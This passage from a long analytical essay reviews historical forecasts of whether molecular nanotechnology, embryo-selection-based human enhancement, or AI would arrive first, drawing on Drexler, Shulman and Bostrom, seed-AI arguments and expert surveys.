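*NanoDebate* (2005), the record of a debate in Nottingham, raises a deeper biological objection. At the scale of a cell, inertia hardly matters and surrounding molecules constantly jostle every part at random. Biological machines are soft and flexible and make use of this jostling, so "fundamentally they work on a different principle" from the ordinary machinery they may resemble. Drexler's later machines would be stiff and resist the jostling. If that is right, the ribosome proves that molecular machines are possible but is only weak evidence that Drexler's kind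 are. The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that he did not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out on technical grounds.

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to look at the question. Its committee gave the subject four pages in its 2006 report. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific mistake in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them either. It thought nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such a manufacturing system, and it recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to something researchers could demonstrate. Two years earlier, Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, reporting no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy noted that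 the Society based its case on only the Smalley correspondence, one paper that Drexler had co-written and the opinion of one Harvard chemist.

These reviews left feasibility open, and even a favourable conclusion would have been little evidence of when the technology would arrive. Hanson admired *Nanosystems* and wrote in *My Critique Of Drexler* that "little in there is likely to be very wrong". But in 2013 he guessed that technology of roughly this kind was 100 to 300 years away.

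### What researchers have built

Researchers have worked on two routes to molecular nanotechnology. The hard route uses a scanning probe microscope, which has a very sharp tip that can move single atoms on a surface. In 1989, researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. But the method produces flat patterns very slowly, and the basic technique has not improved much since.

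Drexler prefers the soft route, which starts with biological molecules. In DNA origami, published by Paul Rothemund in 2006, short strands of DNA pin a long strand into a chosen shape. Protein design has gone further than most people expected in 1986. Drexler was right that designing a protein could be easier than predicting the fold of a natural one. David Baker's group in Seattle designed a protein with a fold unknown in nature in 2003, 17 years before DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold could reliably predict natural folds. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers. Much of the recent progress on Drexler's first step has come from deep learning, the rival technology. The same design tools also raise fears of biological weapons.

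Both routes stop well short of an assembler. DNA origami and designed proteins fold or stick together by themselves, so the designer chooses the final shape but no machine puts the pieces in place. To close this gap, Drexler proposed a device that Open Philanthropy describes as a kind of 3D printer, built from biological molecules and working in liquid. Light signals would move its head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. At each chosen site, the head would remove a protective chemical group so that a building block drifting past could attach there. By 2022, nobody had demonstrated this kind of positional assembly with protein structures. Even after such a demonstration, researchers would still have to use soft machines to build hard ones, and then get the hard ones to build copies of themselves.

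The most recent survey, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024), concluded that development was still at an early stage. Existing applications are mostly in specialised areas, with no single discipline to connect them, and much of the literature is older and speculative.

People who know the field doubt that a breakthrough could come without warning, which makes the slow progress so far stronger evidence than it would otherwise be. Adam Marblestone, a scientist interviewed by Open Philanthropy (2014), expected the work to happen openly, in many stages, with a few years between meaningful advances. The specialists in the 2015 review thought a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was very unlikely to surprise a close observer, unless it came from a secret government project.

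### Why nobody could sell the early versions

Drexler expected commerce to drive the field's progress. He wrote that each step towards assemblers would put the next one in reach "and each will bring immediate rewards". He was right about the earliest steps. The drug company Eli Lilly was already selling human insulin made by bacteria, and engineered proteins still have a large market. But a company can make money from insulin or a better enzyme without moving any closer to an assembler, and its next profitable product is usually another protein.

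The arithmetic of *Nanosystems* shows why the later steps are so hard to sell. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. Suppose each device adds one atom at a time and works at Drexler's rate of a million operations a second. To make a kilogram in 10,000 seconds, a factory needs

5 × 10^25 ÷ (10^6 × 10^4) = 5 × 10^15 devices,

or five million billion. A laboratory that built the first thousand would have achieved something extraordinary and still have no bulk product to sell. Cheap goods become possible only after the devices can make each other in enormous numbers, which is close to the end of the project. Early devices could serve buyers who need tiny amounts of something very precise, such as parts for experimental quantum computers, but that is a small market.

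Governments spent heavily on other kinds of nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy reports that the US federal budget for 2015 included more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, none of it for a focused programme on atomically precise manufacturing. In 2013 the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, written for people choosing careers, treats the low investment as a reason to consider the risk less urgent.

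The best reply to these objections is that nobody has really tried to build the technology. Governments fund plenty of large scientific projects that have no early customers. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the obstacle was a lack of agreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to pursue it. Jones, though sceptical, estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, which is a tenth of what the American initiative received in one year. On this view, private companies stayed away because there were no products to sell, and slow progress is weak evidence of how hard the engineering is.

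That is a fair defence of Drexler and Phoenix's claim that a well-funded effort might succeed within a decade, since nobody has tested the claim. It is a weaker defence of the Center's dates, which were predictions about what would happen, including whether anybody would fund the work. Jones also disagreed about the cause of the delay. He thought that ordinary nanoscience had been testing ideas relevant to *Nanosystems* all along, and that progress was slow mainly because the science is difficult. The effects of funding and difficulty are hard to separate, because funders wanted evidence that the machines could work and researchers needed funding to produce it.

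### Before or after transformative AI

In 2022 a researcher who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute published guesses about when nanotechnology this powerful might arrive, whether or not it used Drexler's stiff machinery. The researcher put the chance that it is possible between 20% and 70%, and the median arrival date, if it is possible, at about 2110. The researcher gave a 1–2% chance that it would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first.

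The chance of getting both by 2040, with AI first, was slightly higher. It came from multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that the nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40% chance that AI would then deliver it before the deadline:

0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 3%.

The researcher warned that all these figures were rough and unstable. The first, the chance of transformative AI by 2040, matters most for the order, and it is the figure that progress in AI has given the most reason to revise. Raising it to 50% while keeping the other two figures gives 10% instead of 3%. With either set of figures, the most likely way to get molecular manufacturing by 2040 is to build transformative AI first.

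## The case that enhanced humans would come first

Early versions of cognitive enhancement already had paying customers, unlike those of molecular manufacturing. Fertility clinics in 2014 were testing embryos for single-gene diseases, and they mainly needed a good genetic predictor to rank embryos by likely intelligence. Enhancement also needed little theory, because geneticists can find DNA variants that are more common among people with high test scores without knowing what those variants do in the brain.

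According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of part of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought biological enhancement would probably succeed after enough incremental progress in existing technologies, while the path to AI was less clear and might involve sudden jumps. He thought genetic technologies might eventually produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who had ever lived. One reader applied Good's argument about self-improving machines to people. Another replied that even a person well beyond any known genius could not be an expert in every field at once, because study takes time.

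Bostrom did not expect enhanced humans to keep up with machines. In The Conversation he wrote that the ultimate limits of machine hardware far exceed those of any biological brain. The enhanced humans would instead oversee the transition, with the help of better institutions. They could do this without outthinking the machines, but they would need to be adults in positions of influence before the machines arrived.

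### Drugs, tools and implants

*Smart Policy* (Bostrom, 2008) defined cognitive enhancement more broadly, to include external tools and some practices that are thousands of years old. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) surveyed methods ranging from education and drugs to genetic modification and brain-computer interfaces. Under the broader definition, the most dramatic gains so far have come from computers and other external tools. But these tools don't change the brain itself, and the case that enhanced humans would come first depends on changing it.

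Bostrom thought drugs were probably not a very promising way to do that. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, told the reading group's organisers that he would not be surprised if creatine, a common supplement, gave ordinary people 3 extra IQ points. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115 on IQ tests, and average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century without any enhancement programme.

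Bostrom also doubted that brain implants would produce superintelligence. They carry substantial health risks, and eyes, ears and hands already move information in and out of the brain well. The brain probably has bottlenecks other than input and output. He thought copying knowledge directly from one brain to another was infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

The brain implants that worked in 2014 relieved Parkinson's disease or helped paralysed patients communicate or control robot arms. Neuralink, the best-known implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024, and its early patients, who were paralysed, have mainly used it to control computers. These treatments are valuable, but they restore abilities that most people already have, and no implant has made a healthy person markedly more intelligent.

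### The gain from choosing among embryos

Genetic selection was the most developed proposal. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could raise intelligence.

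Sibling embryos differ because each inherits a different random half of each parent's genes. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that these differences produce a bell curve of IQs with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That was cautious, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their table and gives a range of 7 to 11. If a predictor captured these differences perfectly, the average gain over a randomly chosen embryo would be

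gain = E(n) × 7.5,

where E(n) is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten embryos, E(10) is about 1.54, so the gain is 11.5 points.

Real predictors capture much less. Suppose a score explains a share R² of the IQ differences in a population. Half of the genetic variation lies between families, where it cannot help a couple choose among their own embryos. The score's useful spread is therefore

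15 × √(R² ÷ 2).

An R² of 0.5 gives 7.5 points, the spread that Shulman and Bostrom assumed. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical blog post on the genetics, puts the accuracy of current IQ scores at 4.9%, which gives a spread of only 2.3 points. The writer puts the ceiling for scores of this type at 14%, which gives 4.0 points. These are the expected gains in IQ points:

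| Embryos to choose from | E(n) | Perfect predictor | 14% of variance | 4.9% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, and it takes about 1,000 embryos to double the gain from ten. The gain grows with the square root of the variance the score explains, so a score that explains about a tenth as much variance as the perfect predictor still delivers nearly a third of the gain.

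Carmi and colleagues got a similar answer from a simulation. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the best of ten simulated embryos had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the average of the ten, and that five embryos is a more realistic number. For comparison, one person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points between two tests a month apart.

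Losses during IVF also reduce the gain. The best embryo may not survive freezing, and the next may fail to implant or end in a miscarriage. Branwen (2016), in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients. With the genetic predictors available that year, selecting from ten embryos would in theory add about 3 IQ points, but the expected gain for these patients was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

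Geneticists disagree about how good the scores can become. Branwen estimated that common DNA variants explain at least 33% of the variance in existing intelligence scores, enough to gain about 9 points by selecting from ten embryos, and that better tests would raise the figure to 44%. The 14% ceiling comes from comparing siblings, which removes much of the influence of family background. Sibling comparisons are the better guide here, since a couple's embryos all share the same background. But a short or unreliable intelligence test would make the ceiling look lower than it is.

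A stranger result suggests that geneticists do not yet fully understand what the scores measure. In UK Biobank, a large British health database, the direct effects of genetic variants on a person's own IQ had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. Variants that seemed to raise IQ in children who carried them tended to be linked to lower IQ in children whose parents carried them but who did not inherit them. The researchers suspected that the volunteers were an unrepresentative sample, but simulating strong bias of that kind produced a correlation of only −0.26. The writer of the critical blog post thinks unknown confounding, possibly across several generations, is a more likely explanation than genes really reversing their effects between generations.

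### Iterated embryo selection

Shulman and Bostrom thought a second technology could make selection far more powerful. If laboratories could turn embryonic stem cells into working eggs and sperm, they could run many generations of selection without waiting for anyone to be born:

1. Read the DNA of a group of embryos and pick those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
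3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make another group of embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large, then implant the final embryos.

The gains accumulate because each round starts from the embryos chosen in the previous one. A single choice among 100 embryos adds 5.9 points with today's predictor. Ten rounds of choosing the best of ten would take about five years and add at most 36 points, or 115 with a perfect predictor. The real gains would be smaller because each round reduces the variation left for the next, but these figures show why people thought the technique could take humans beyond their present range.

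A participant in the online discussion *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* traced iterated embryo selection to a 1998 paper by Haley and Visscher. Shulman described a human version in 2009, and in *In vitro eugenics* (2013) Sparrow called it the deliberate breeding of human beings in the laboratory.

Some expectations went much further than a hundred points. The physicist Stephen Hsu speculated that there might be room for 30 to 40 standard deviations of genetic improvement, since breeders had achieved changes of that size in traits such as milk production. In the online discussion, Shulman advised against putting much confidence in such figures. Extreme milk production makes cows less able to survive in the wild, whereas intelligence was useful to wild humans, so evolution had probably taken more of the easy improvements already. Gene variants with similar effects may also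 add less when one person carries many of them.

Shulman and Bostrom also acknowledged drawbacks for families. Iterated selection needs many donors, or extra effort to weed out harmful recessive genes, to keep inbreeding from harming the children. The children would be less related to their parents and more related to one another, which could deter parents. Branwen notes that laboratories could cross the final embryos with the parents' own cells, but this would undo most of the improvement.

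### The wait for a child to grow up

Even with a perfect technique, an enhanced child would still have to grow up, and more money would not speed that up. Shulman and Bostrom conceded that at least twenty years would pass between choosing an embryo and having a productive adult. A child conceived in 2014, when they published, is about eleven today. Branwen dates the first birth after polygenic screening to mid-2020, so that child will turn twenty in 2040.

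By the forecasts of 2014, enhanced humans could still have come first, but only narrowly. People selected as embryos would have had to be conceived by about 2029 to be adults before 2050, the AI researchers' even-odds date. Simple selection could easily have started by then, but its gains would have been too small to transform much. Iterated selection might have been strong enough, but it needed laboratory-made eggs and sperm, which nobody could produce. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* gives 2033 as the median forecast for the first live birth from such cells. Someone born that year would turn twenty in 2053, and one live birth is much easier to achieve than ten successive generations in a laboratory.

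### Screening and stem-cell eggs since 2014

Shulman and Bostrom correctly expected modest embryo selection to become feasible within five to ten years. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how the company Genomic Prediction began ranking embryos by their risk of common diseases. The company claimed that choosing the best of five embryos could cut the chance of type 2 diabetes from 30% to 20%. Orchid Health entered the market in 2023 with whole-genome sequencing. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2025) recounts an undercover investigation by the British campaign group Hope not Hate, which found that Heliospect Genomics had offered wealthy couples selection for intelligence.

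Predictors have improved more slowly than enthusiasts hoped. In the 2013 online discussion, one participant estimated that choosing among ten embryos could add at most just under 3 points, and expected larger genetic studies to multiply that gain at least several times within the decade. Current predictors explain 4.9% of the variance, which gives a gain of 3.6 points. A reader's comment in Aporia reports that the online calculator of Herasight, another company that sells embryo screening, shows a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos. That would require a predictor that explains about 18% of the variance, above the 14% ceiling. Either the ceiling is too low or the company is too optimistic, and independent tests on siblings could show which.

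In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly explains that most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, because they also care about disease. With few embryos to choose from, selecting for several traits at once limits the gain on each. *What embryo selection can’t do (yet)* points out that parents would need dozens or hundreds of embryos to select for many traits, far more than IVF now provides.

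Eggs made from stem cells would remove that limit, and iterated selection also depends on them. Scientists have made steady progress with mice and rats, but Chapman wrote in *Do Pluripotent Stem Cells Offer a New Path to Reproduction?* that nobody had yet succeeded with human eggs. In September 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University reported making fertilisable human eggs by a different method, which places the nucleus of a skin cell in a donor egg stripped of its own nucleus. The resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes, and the method uses up one donated egg for each new one, so it would not supply eggs by the hundred. Branwen saw no cost curve or other regular trend in this research from which to extrapolate a date.

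Gene editing would avoid the need for many embryos. But it requires knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence, while polygenic scores can use variants that are only correlated with it. Each edit would also raise intelligence very little and might damage the cell.

### Ethical objections and replies

Hope not Hate described its findings as a revival of eugenics. In the same investigation, it also uncovered an active "race research" network. The New Atlantis criticised the ethicists and scientists around such technologies for raising ethical questions without seriously considering that a line of research may simply be wrong. It gave Bostrom's interest in iterated selection as an example. A critic in PoliticsHome (2025) called the mechanical view of intelligence behind embryo selection "hugely simplified" and noted that the practice is unlawful in Britain.

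Inequality is a more practical worry, because screening costs thousands of dollars. An essay from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, argues that governments could pay for it. European countries with public health care are well placed to do so, though the essay concedes that fair access may be harder elsewhere. Public funding would address unequal access to selection within a rich country, but it would do less about inequality between countries that enhance their children and countries that don't.

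Public opinion was against selecting embryos for intelligence. In three surveys, 13% to 28% of respondents approved of genetic testing for that purpose. Shulman and Bostrom compared this with attitudes to IVF, which were similar until the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and then improved dramatically. The comparison is encouraging for supporters, but iterated selection would weaken the genetic tie between parent and child that IVF made possible for infertile couples.

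One reader of *SRG 4* objected that enhancement might not reduce the risk of catastrophe, because smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas. Bostrom had already granted that smarter people would build AI sooner, so his case requires their better judgement to outweigh the lost time. In the 2013 discussion, a defender of enhancement pointed out that countries with higher incomes, education and test scores give more foreign aid and contribute more to global public goods. This is weak evidence, because rich countries can afford to be generous whatever their citizens' test scores.

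### Who expected enhancement first

Although Bostrom preferred that enhanced humans come first, he and Shulman expected embryo selection to affect the economy only in the second half of the century. According to the abstract of *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, embryo selection used alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" impacts over the next 50 years. Bostrom and Shulman thought eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable very large changes, but only if the technique worked in humans. Compared with the survey date of 2050 for AI, their forecast for embryo selection puts AI slightly ahead.

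Pearce, who described a gene-editing route to superintelligence, came closest to predicting that enhanced humans would come before AI, though he thought even accelerating genetic change would be comparatively slow. Most other supporters of enhancement, including those who now propose halting AI until humans are enhanced, have argued for it because they expect AI to arrive first if nobody intervenes.

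## The case that AI would come first, as argued before 2015

The expectation that AI would come first predates the successes of deep learning. The Singularity Institute organised its work around Good's idea of self-improving machines. Yudkowsky and colleagues described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", Good's name for the runaway improvement he foresaw. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* treats directly programming a machine as the default way to get greater-than-human intelligence, and emulation, cognitive enhancement and brain-computer interfaces as alternatives.

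Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 online interview that human-level machine intelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. His 50% date was 36 years earlier than the median date Sandberg later estimated for brain emulation.

Supporters of nanotechnology took AI seriously too. A Foresight Institute blog post called nanotechnology versus AI a "perennial question" and suggested that AI could be the safer of the two if built well. It compared other powerful technologies to guns for children lost in a wood full of wolves, and a well-built AI to sending them an adult.

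### Seed AI

The alternatives to AI all needed equipment or materials that did not yet exist. Brain emulation needed faster brain scanners, and molecular manufacturing needed its first positioning machines. Even a perfectly selected embryo would take twenty years to grow up. An AI researcher already had a computer, could often test a new idea the same day, and could copy a working program at almost no cost. In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, part of an early version of their 2012 paper, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave copying as a reason to focus on digital minds instead of enhanced humans. Their argument favours AI over enhancement but not over emulation, since emulations could be copied too.

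The most ambitious proposal was the seed AI, a fairly modest program that can improve its own design. At first it would need to be good at little except AI programming. It would rewrite part of itself, the improved program would find changes that the old one had missed, and the process would repeat. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which has the same title as his later book, described a scenario in which each cycle is faster than the last and the program becomes radically superintelligent within weeks or even hours.

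Whether this happens depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. In the chapter that Yudkowsky (2008) published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he compared the process with a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose an improvement of size 1 lets the program find new improvements of total size k, and those have a proportional effect in turn. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is 0.5, the total approaches 2 and the program stalls. If k is 0.9, the total approaches 10. If k is 1 or more, it grows without limit. A small difference in design could therefore determine whether a program stalls or keeps going, and progress might look slow until shortly before it became very fast.

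If AI needed only one such insight, it could arrive at almost any time, so Bostrom could not rule out early AI the way he had ruled out early emulation. In his 2014 book, he wrote that someone could probably, in principle, write a seed AI for an ordinary personal computer of the day. He thought it conceivable but unlikely that anyone would soon find the insight needed to do it.

This is a good argument that AI might come first by surprise, but a weaker argument that it probably would. Nobody knew how many more insights AI needed, so it could also have been very far away. In 2009 Bostrom gave some weight to each of three possibilities: that human-level AI would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. He was more certain that approaches based on the brain would succeed eventually, because researchers could work out piece by piece how an existing intelligent system functions. But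 he thought some "unnatural or hybrid" approach might well get there sooner.

Hanson doubted that a single insight would matter so much. MIRI later published his debate with Yudkowsky as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* similarly argued that technologies almost always improve fairly smoothly. Another participant replied with an example from code-breaking. The designer of a cipher called Nimbus believed that an attacker would have to try all 2^128 keys, but less than a year after its publication, someone found an attack that took about a thousand (2^10) steps. So an insight can suddenly make a hard problem easy. But the same participant pointed out that this rarely happens to ciphers that have been around for a long time. AI was also an old problem, which researchers had been working on since the 1950s.

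### Computing power in place of insight

Another argument for AI relied on computers getting cheaper. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom estimated the computing power of the brain. He assumed 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses that carry 100 signals a second, and about 5 bits in each signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17,

or roughly 10^17 operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a much lower figure, 10^14, by working out how much computing it takes to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. Bostrom expected supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. They passed the lower figure by 2005 and the higher one in about 2018.

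Bostrom also used these figures to explain AI's poor record. For decades, AI researchers had worked with only about a million operations a second, because their budgets fell as fast as computers became cheaper. Moravec described how they went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. Bostrom compared the machines of the 1970s to insects. If he was right, the early failures were weak evidence about what researchers could do with a hundred million times as much computing power.

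Faster computers still need programs, and one crude way to find them is to search. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so a computer might repeat the process by generating simulated brains, testing them and varying the best ones. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom's quick calculation suggested that this would be too expensive for a century. He estimated that it would take 10^30 to 10^40 units of work, where a unit is a year of computing at one operation a second. One participant guessed that success would be worth about $500 billion, and that this budget would buy roughly 10^20 units. That made the search too expensive by a factor of 10^10 to 10^20, and another 35 years of hardware progress would reduce the gap by a factor of only about 10^5.

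The participant then suggested how engineers could be more efficient than nature. Quicker tests of each simulated creature might save a factor of 10^5. Backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, might save a factor of 10^10, because it calculates how each connection in a network should change to reduce its errors, whereas evolution relies on random changes. The participant gave at least a 1% chance that, with a clear theory of evolution and enough motivation, the project was already feasible in 2014. Another participant objected that Bostrom's estimate covered only the neurons. The builders would also need a simulated environment that rewarded general intelligence, and nobody knew how to design one.

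Yudkowsky feared that researchers would build AI by accumulating algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding how the combined system functioned, and would then believe without good reason that it was friendly. He thought cheaper hardware made this more likely because it let people build AI with less knowledge.

### A by-product of brain research

AI might also come first because it requires less knowledge of the brain than emulation does. In 1998, Bostrom explained why partial knowledge of the brain might be enough to build AI. He later expected emulation research to produce neuromorphic AI before even a crude emulation.

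The main risk for brain-inspired AI research was that each human ability might depend on its own complicated inborn wiring, which researchers would have to copy. Bostrom cited evidence against this. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. These results suggest that much of the cortex is a general learning device that gets most of its structure from experience. Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. An AI project would need those rules and a suitable starting structure, while an emulation project would also have to record everything a particular brain had learned.

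Bostrom expected funding for AI to continue because every step towards it would bring large profits. Software can be useful long before it is intelligent, so AI avoided a problem facing molecular manufacturing, whose early versions nobody would buy.

### The method that worked

So far, these writers have been right about the order, since AI has advanced much further than emulation, molecular manufacturing or strong human enhancement. But most of them expected a different kind of AI. Nobody has written a seed AI on a personal computer. AI pulled ahead through very large neural networks, which companies train on enormous amounts of data using expensive computers. Self-improvement may still become important, because these networks now help their developers build the next ones, but large-scale training made them capable enough to help.

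Bostrom was right about the hardware, but he wrongly thought backpropagation unsuitable for large networks. He also pointed out that backpropagation needs a detailed error signal for every output, and it was not clear to him how anyone could provide this outside certain well-defined tasks. Language models avoid the difficulty because they learn by predicting the next word of existing text, and the text supplies the right answer.

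Some early researchers believed that networks trained by backpropagation would be "intelligent", and Yudkowsky compared this belief to alchemy. His criticism of their reasoning was fair, because they had no good account of why training would produce intelligence. But developers later used backpropagation to build very capable systems without understanding them deeply, which is close to the outcome he feared.

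Legg, Muehlhauser and Salamon came closer to predicting the method that worked. Legg has said that he first arrived at his 2028 forecast in about 2001, by considering how fast computing power and data would grow. In their 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon listed massive datasets among the things that could speed up AI, and noted that data had brought the greatest advances in speech recognition and translation. They also listed progress in neuroscience and better algorithms, so they did not single out the combination that would succeed.

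### How many people expected AI first

Two surveys by the Future of Humanity Institute give some idea of how common the AI-first view was, although neither asked people to put all four technologies in order. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reported an informal poll from the institute's Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity or social skills. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom also asked what the first such machine would most likely be:

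| Most likely first human-level machine intelligence | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely close to biology (whole brain emulation) | 8 |
| Substantially inspired by biology | 12 |
| Completely artificial | 12 |

A quarter of the 32 people who answered expected emulation, and the rest expected some form of AI. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the result was statistically indistinguishable from an even three-way split, but even then two thirds of respondents would have expected AI. The host institute had produced the emulation roadmap, so its conference probably attracted more supporters of emulation than an ordinary AI meeting would have.

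Some respondents thought emulation would matter even if it did not come first. Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents to name a milestone after which human-level machine intelligence would be no more than five years away. About a third of the 24 replies mentioned emulating a brain, usually an animal's. One respondent would also have accepted, as a milestone, a confident expectation that Drexler's nanotechnology was two years away.

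Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, described a larger survey that they ran in 2012 and 2013. It was the source of the 2050 date for AI that Bostrom cited in The Conversation. They asked when there would be a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and got replies from four groups:

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
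|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All groups | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute the most to such a machine. Respondents could choose as many as they liked. These are some of the results:

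| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

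In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents chose cognitive science, the study of how minds work, more often than any other approach to AI. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which later succeeded together, were each chosen by fewer than 40%. Experts could therefore expect AI within a few decades and still disagree about which approach would produce it. There was no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave.

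The 29% for emulation depends heavily on the AGI conferences, which supplied about 33 people, or two thirds of everyone who chose it. None of the most cited authors chose it, but only 29 of the 100 replied, so the true share among all 100 could have been as high as about 10%. Even so, their dates are close to a forecast for AI built without emulation. Combining those dates with Sandberg's model of emulation, and treating the two as independent, gives AI roughly a 70% chance of coming first. The true figure could be quite different, because both technologies depend on faster computers and so are not fully independent.

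People who thought the subject misguided may have been less likely to reply to Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more replies. Two came from the group of most-cited authors, and both gave earlier dates than that group's median. Three replies are too few to show whether skeptics were less likely to respond.

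In an earlier poll, many people in the field thought AI was distant. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose more than fifty years and 41% chose never. Someone who chose more than fifty years could still have expected AI before brain emulation, but would have had little reason to think about which would come first.

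The surveys suggest that fairly few people had made a firm prediction that deep learning could later reverse. Hanson and about a quarter of the 2011 respondents favored emulation, but even they had only named it as the most likely route. The surveys do not measure support for nanotechnology or enhancement, though few writers publicly predicted that either would come before AI. Many more people were unsure what would come first, or expected AI so late that the order hardly mattered to them.

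## Whether general AI required understanding the brain

Among the researchers Müller and Bostrom surveyed, cognitive science and algorithms found by studying the brain were both more popular than neural networks or large datasets. AI researchers had worked for half a century without finding a theory of general intelligence, and the brain was the only working example, so it was reasonable to expect more from studying it than from guessing.

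### The brain as a blueprint

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) gave this expectation a timetable. He wrote that scientists were just getting tools good enough to start reverse-engineering the brain, and that they already had impressive models of a couple of dozen of its several hundred regions. He thought that within two decades they would understand in detail how every region worked, and that there would be effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

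Much of the timetable depended on brain scanning, which Kurzweil believed was doubling in resolution every year. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by the AI forecasting researchers at AI Impacts, he assumed that the ability to model the brain would follow closely behind the scans and data. This assumption was weak, because biologists had published the complete wiring of a worm in 1986 and still could not emulate it. Kurzweil nonetheless replied that he had consistently said 2029 when O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him how long a functioning artificial brain would take.

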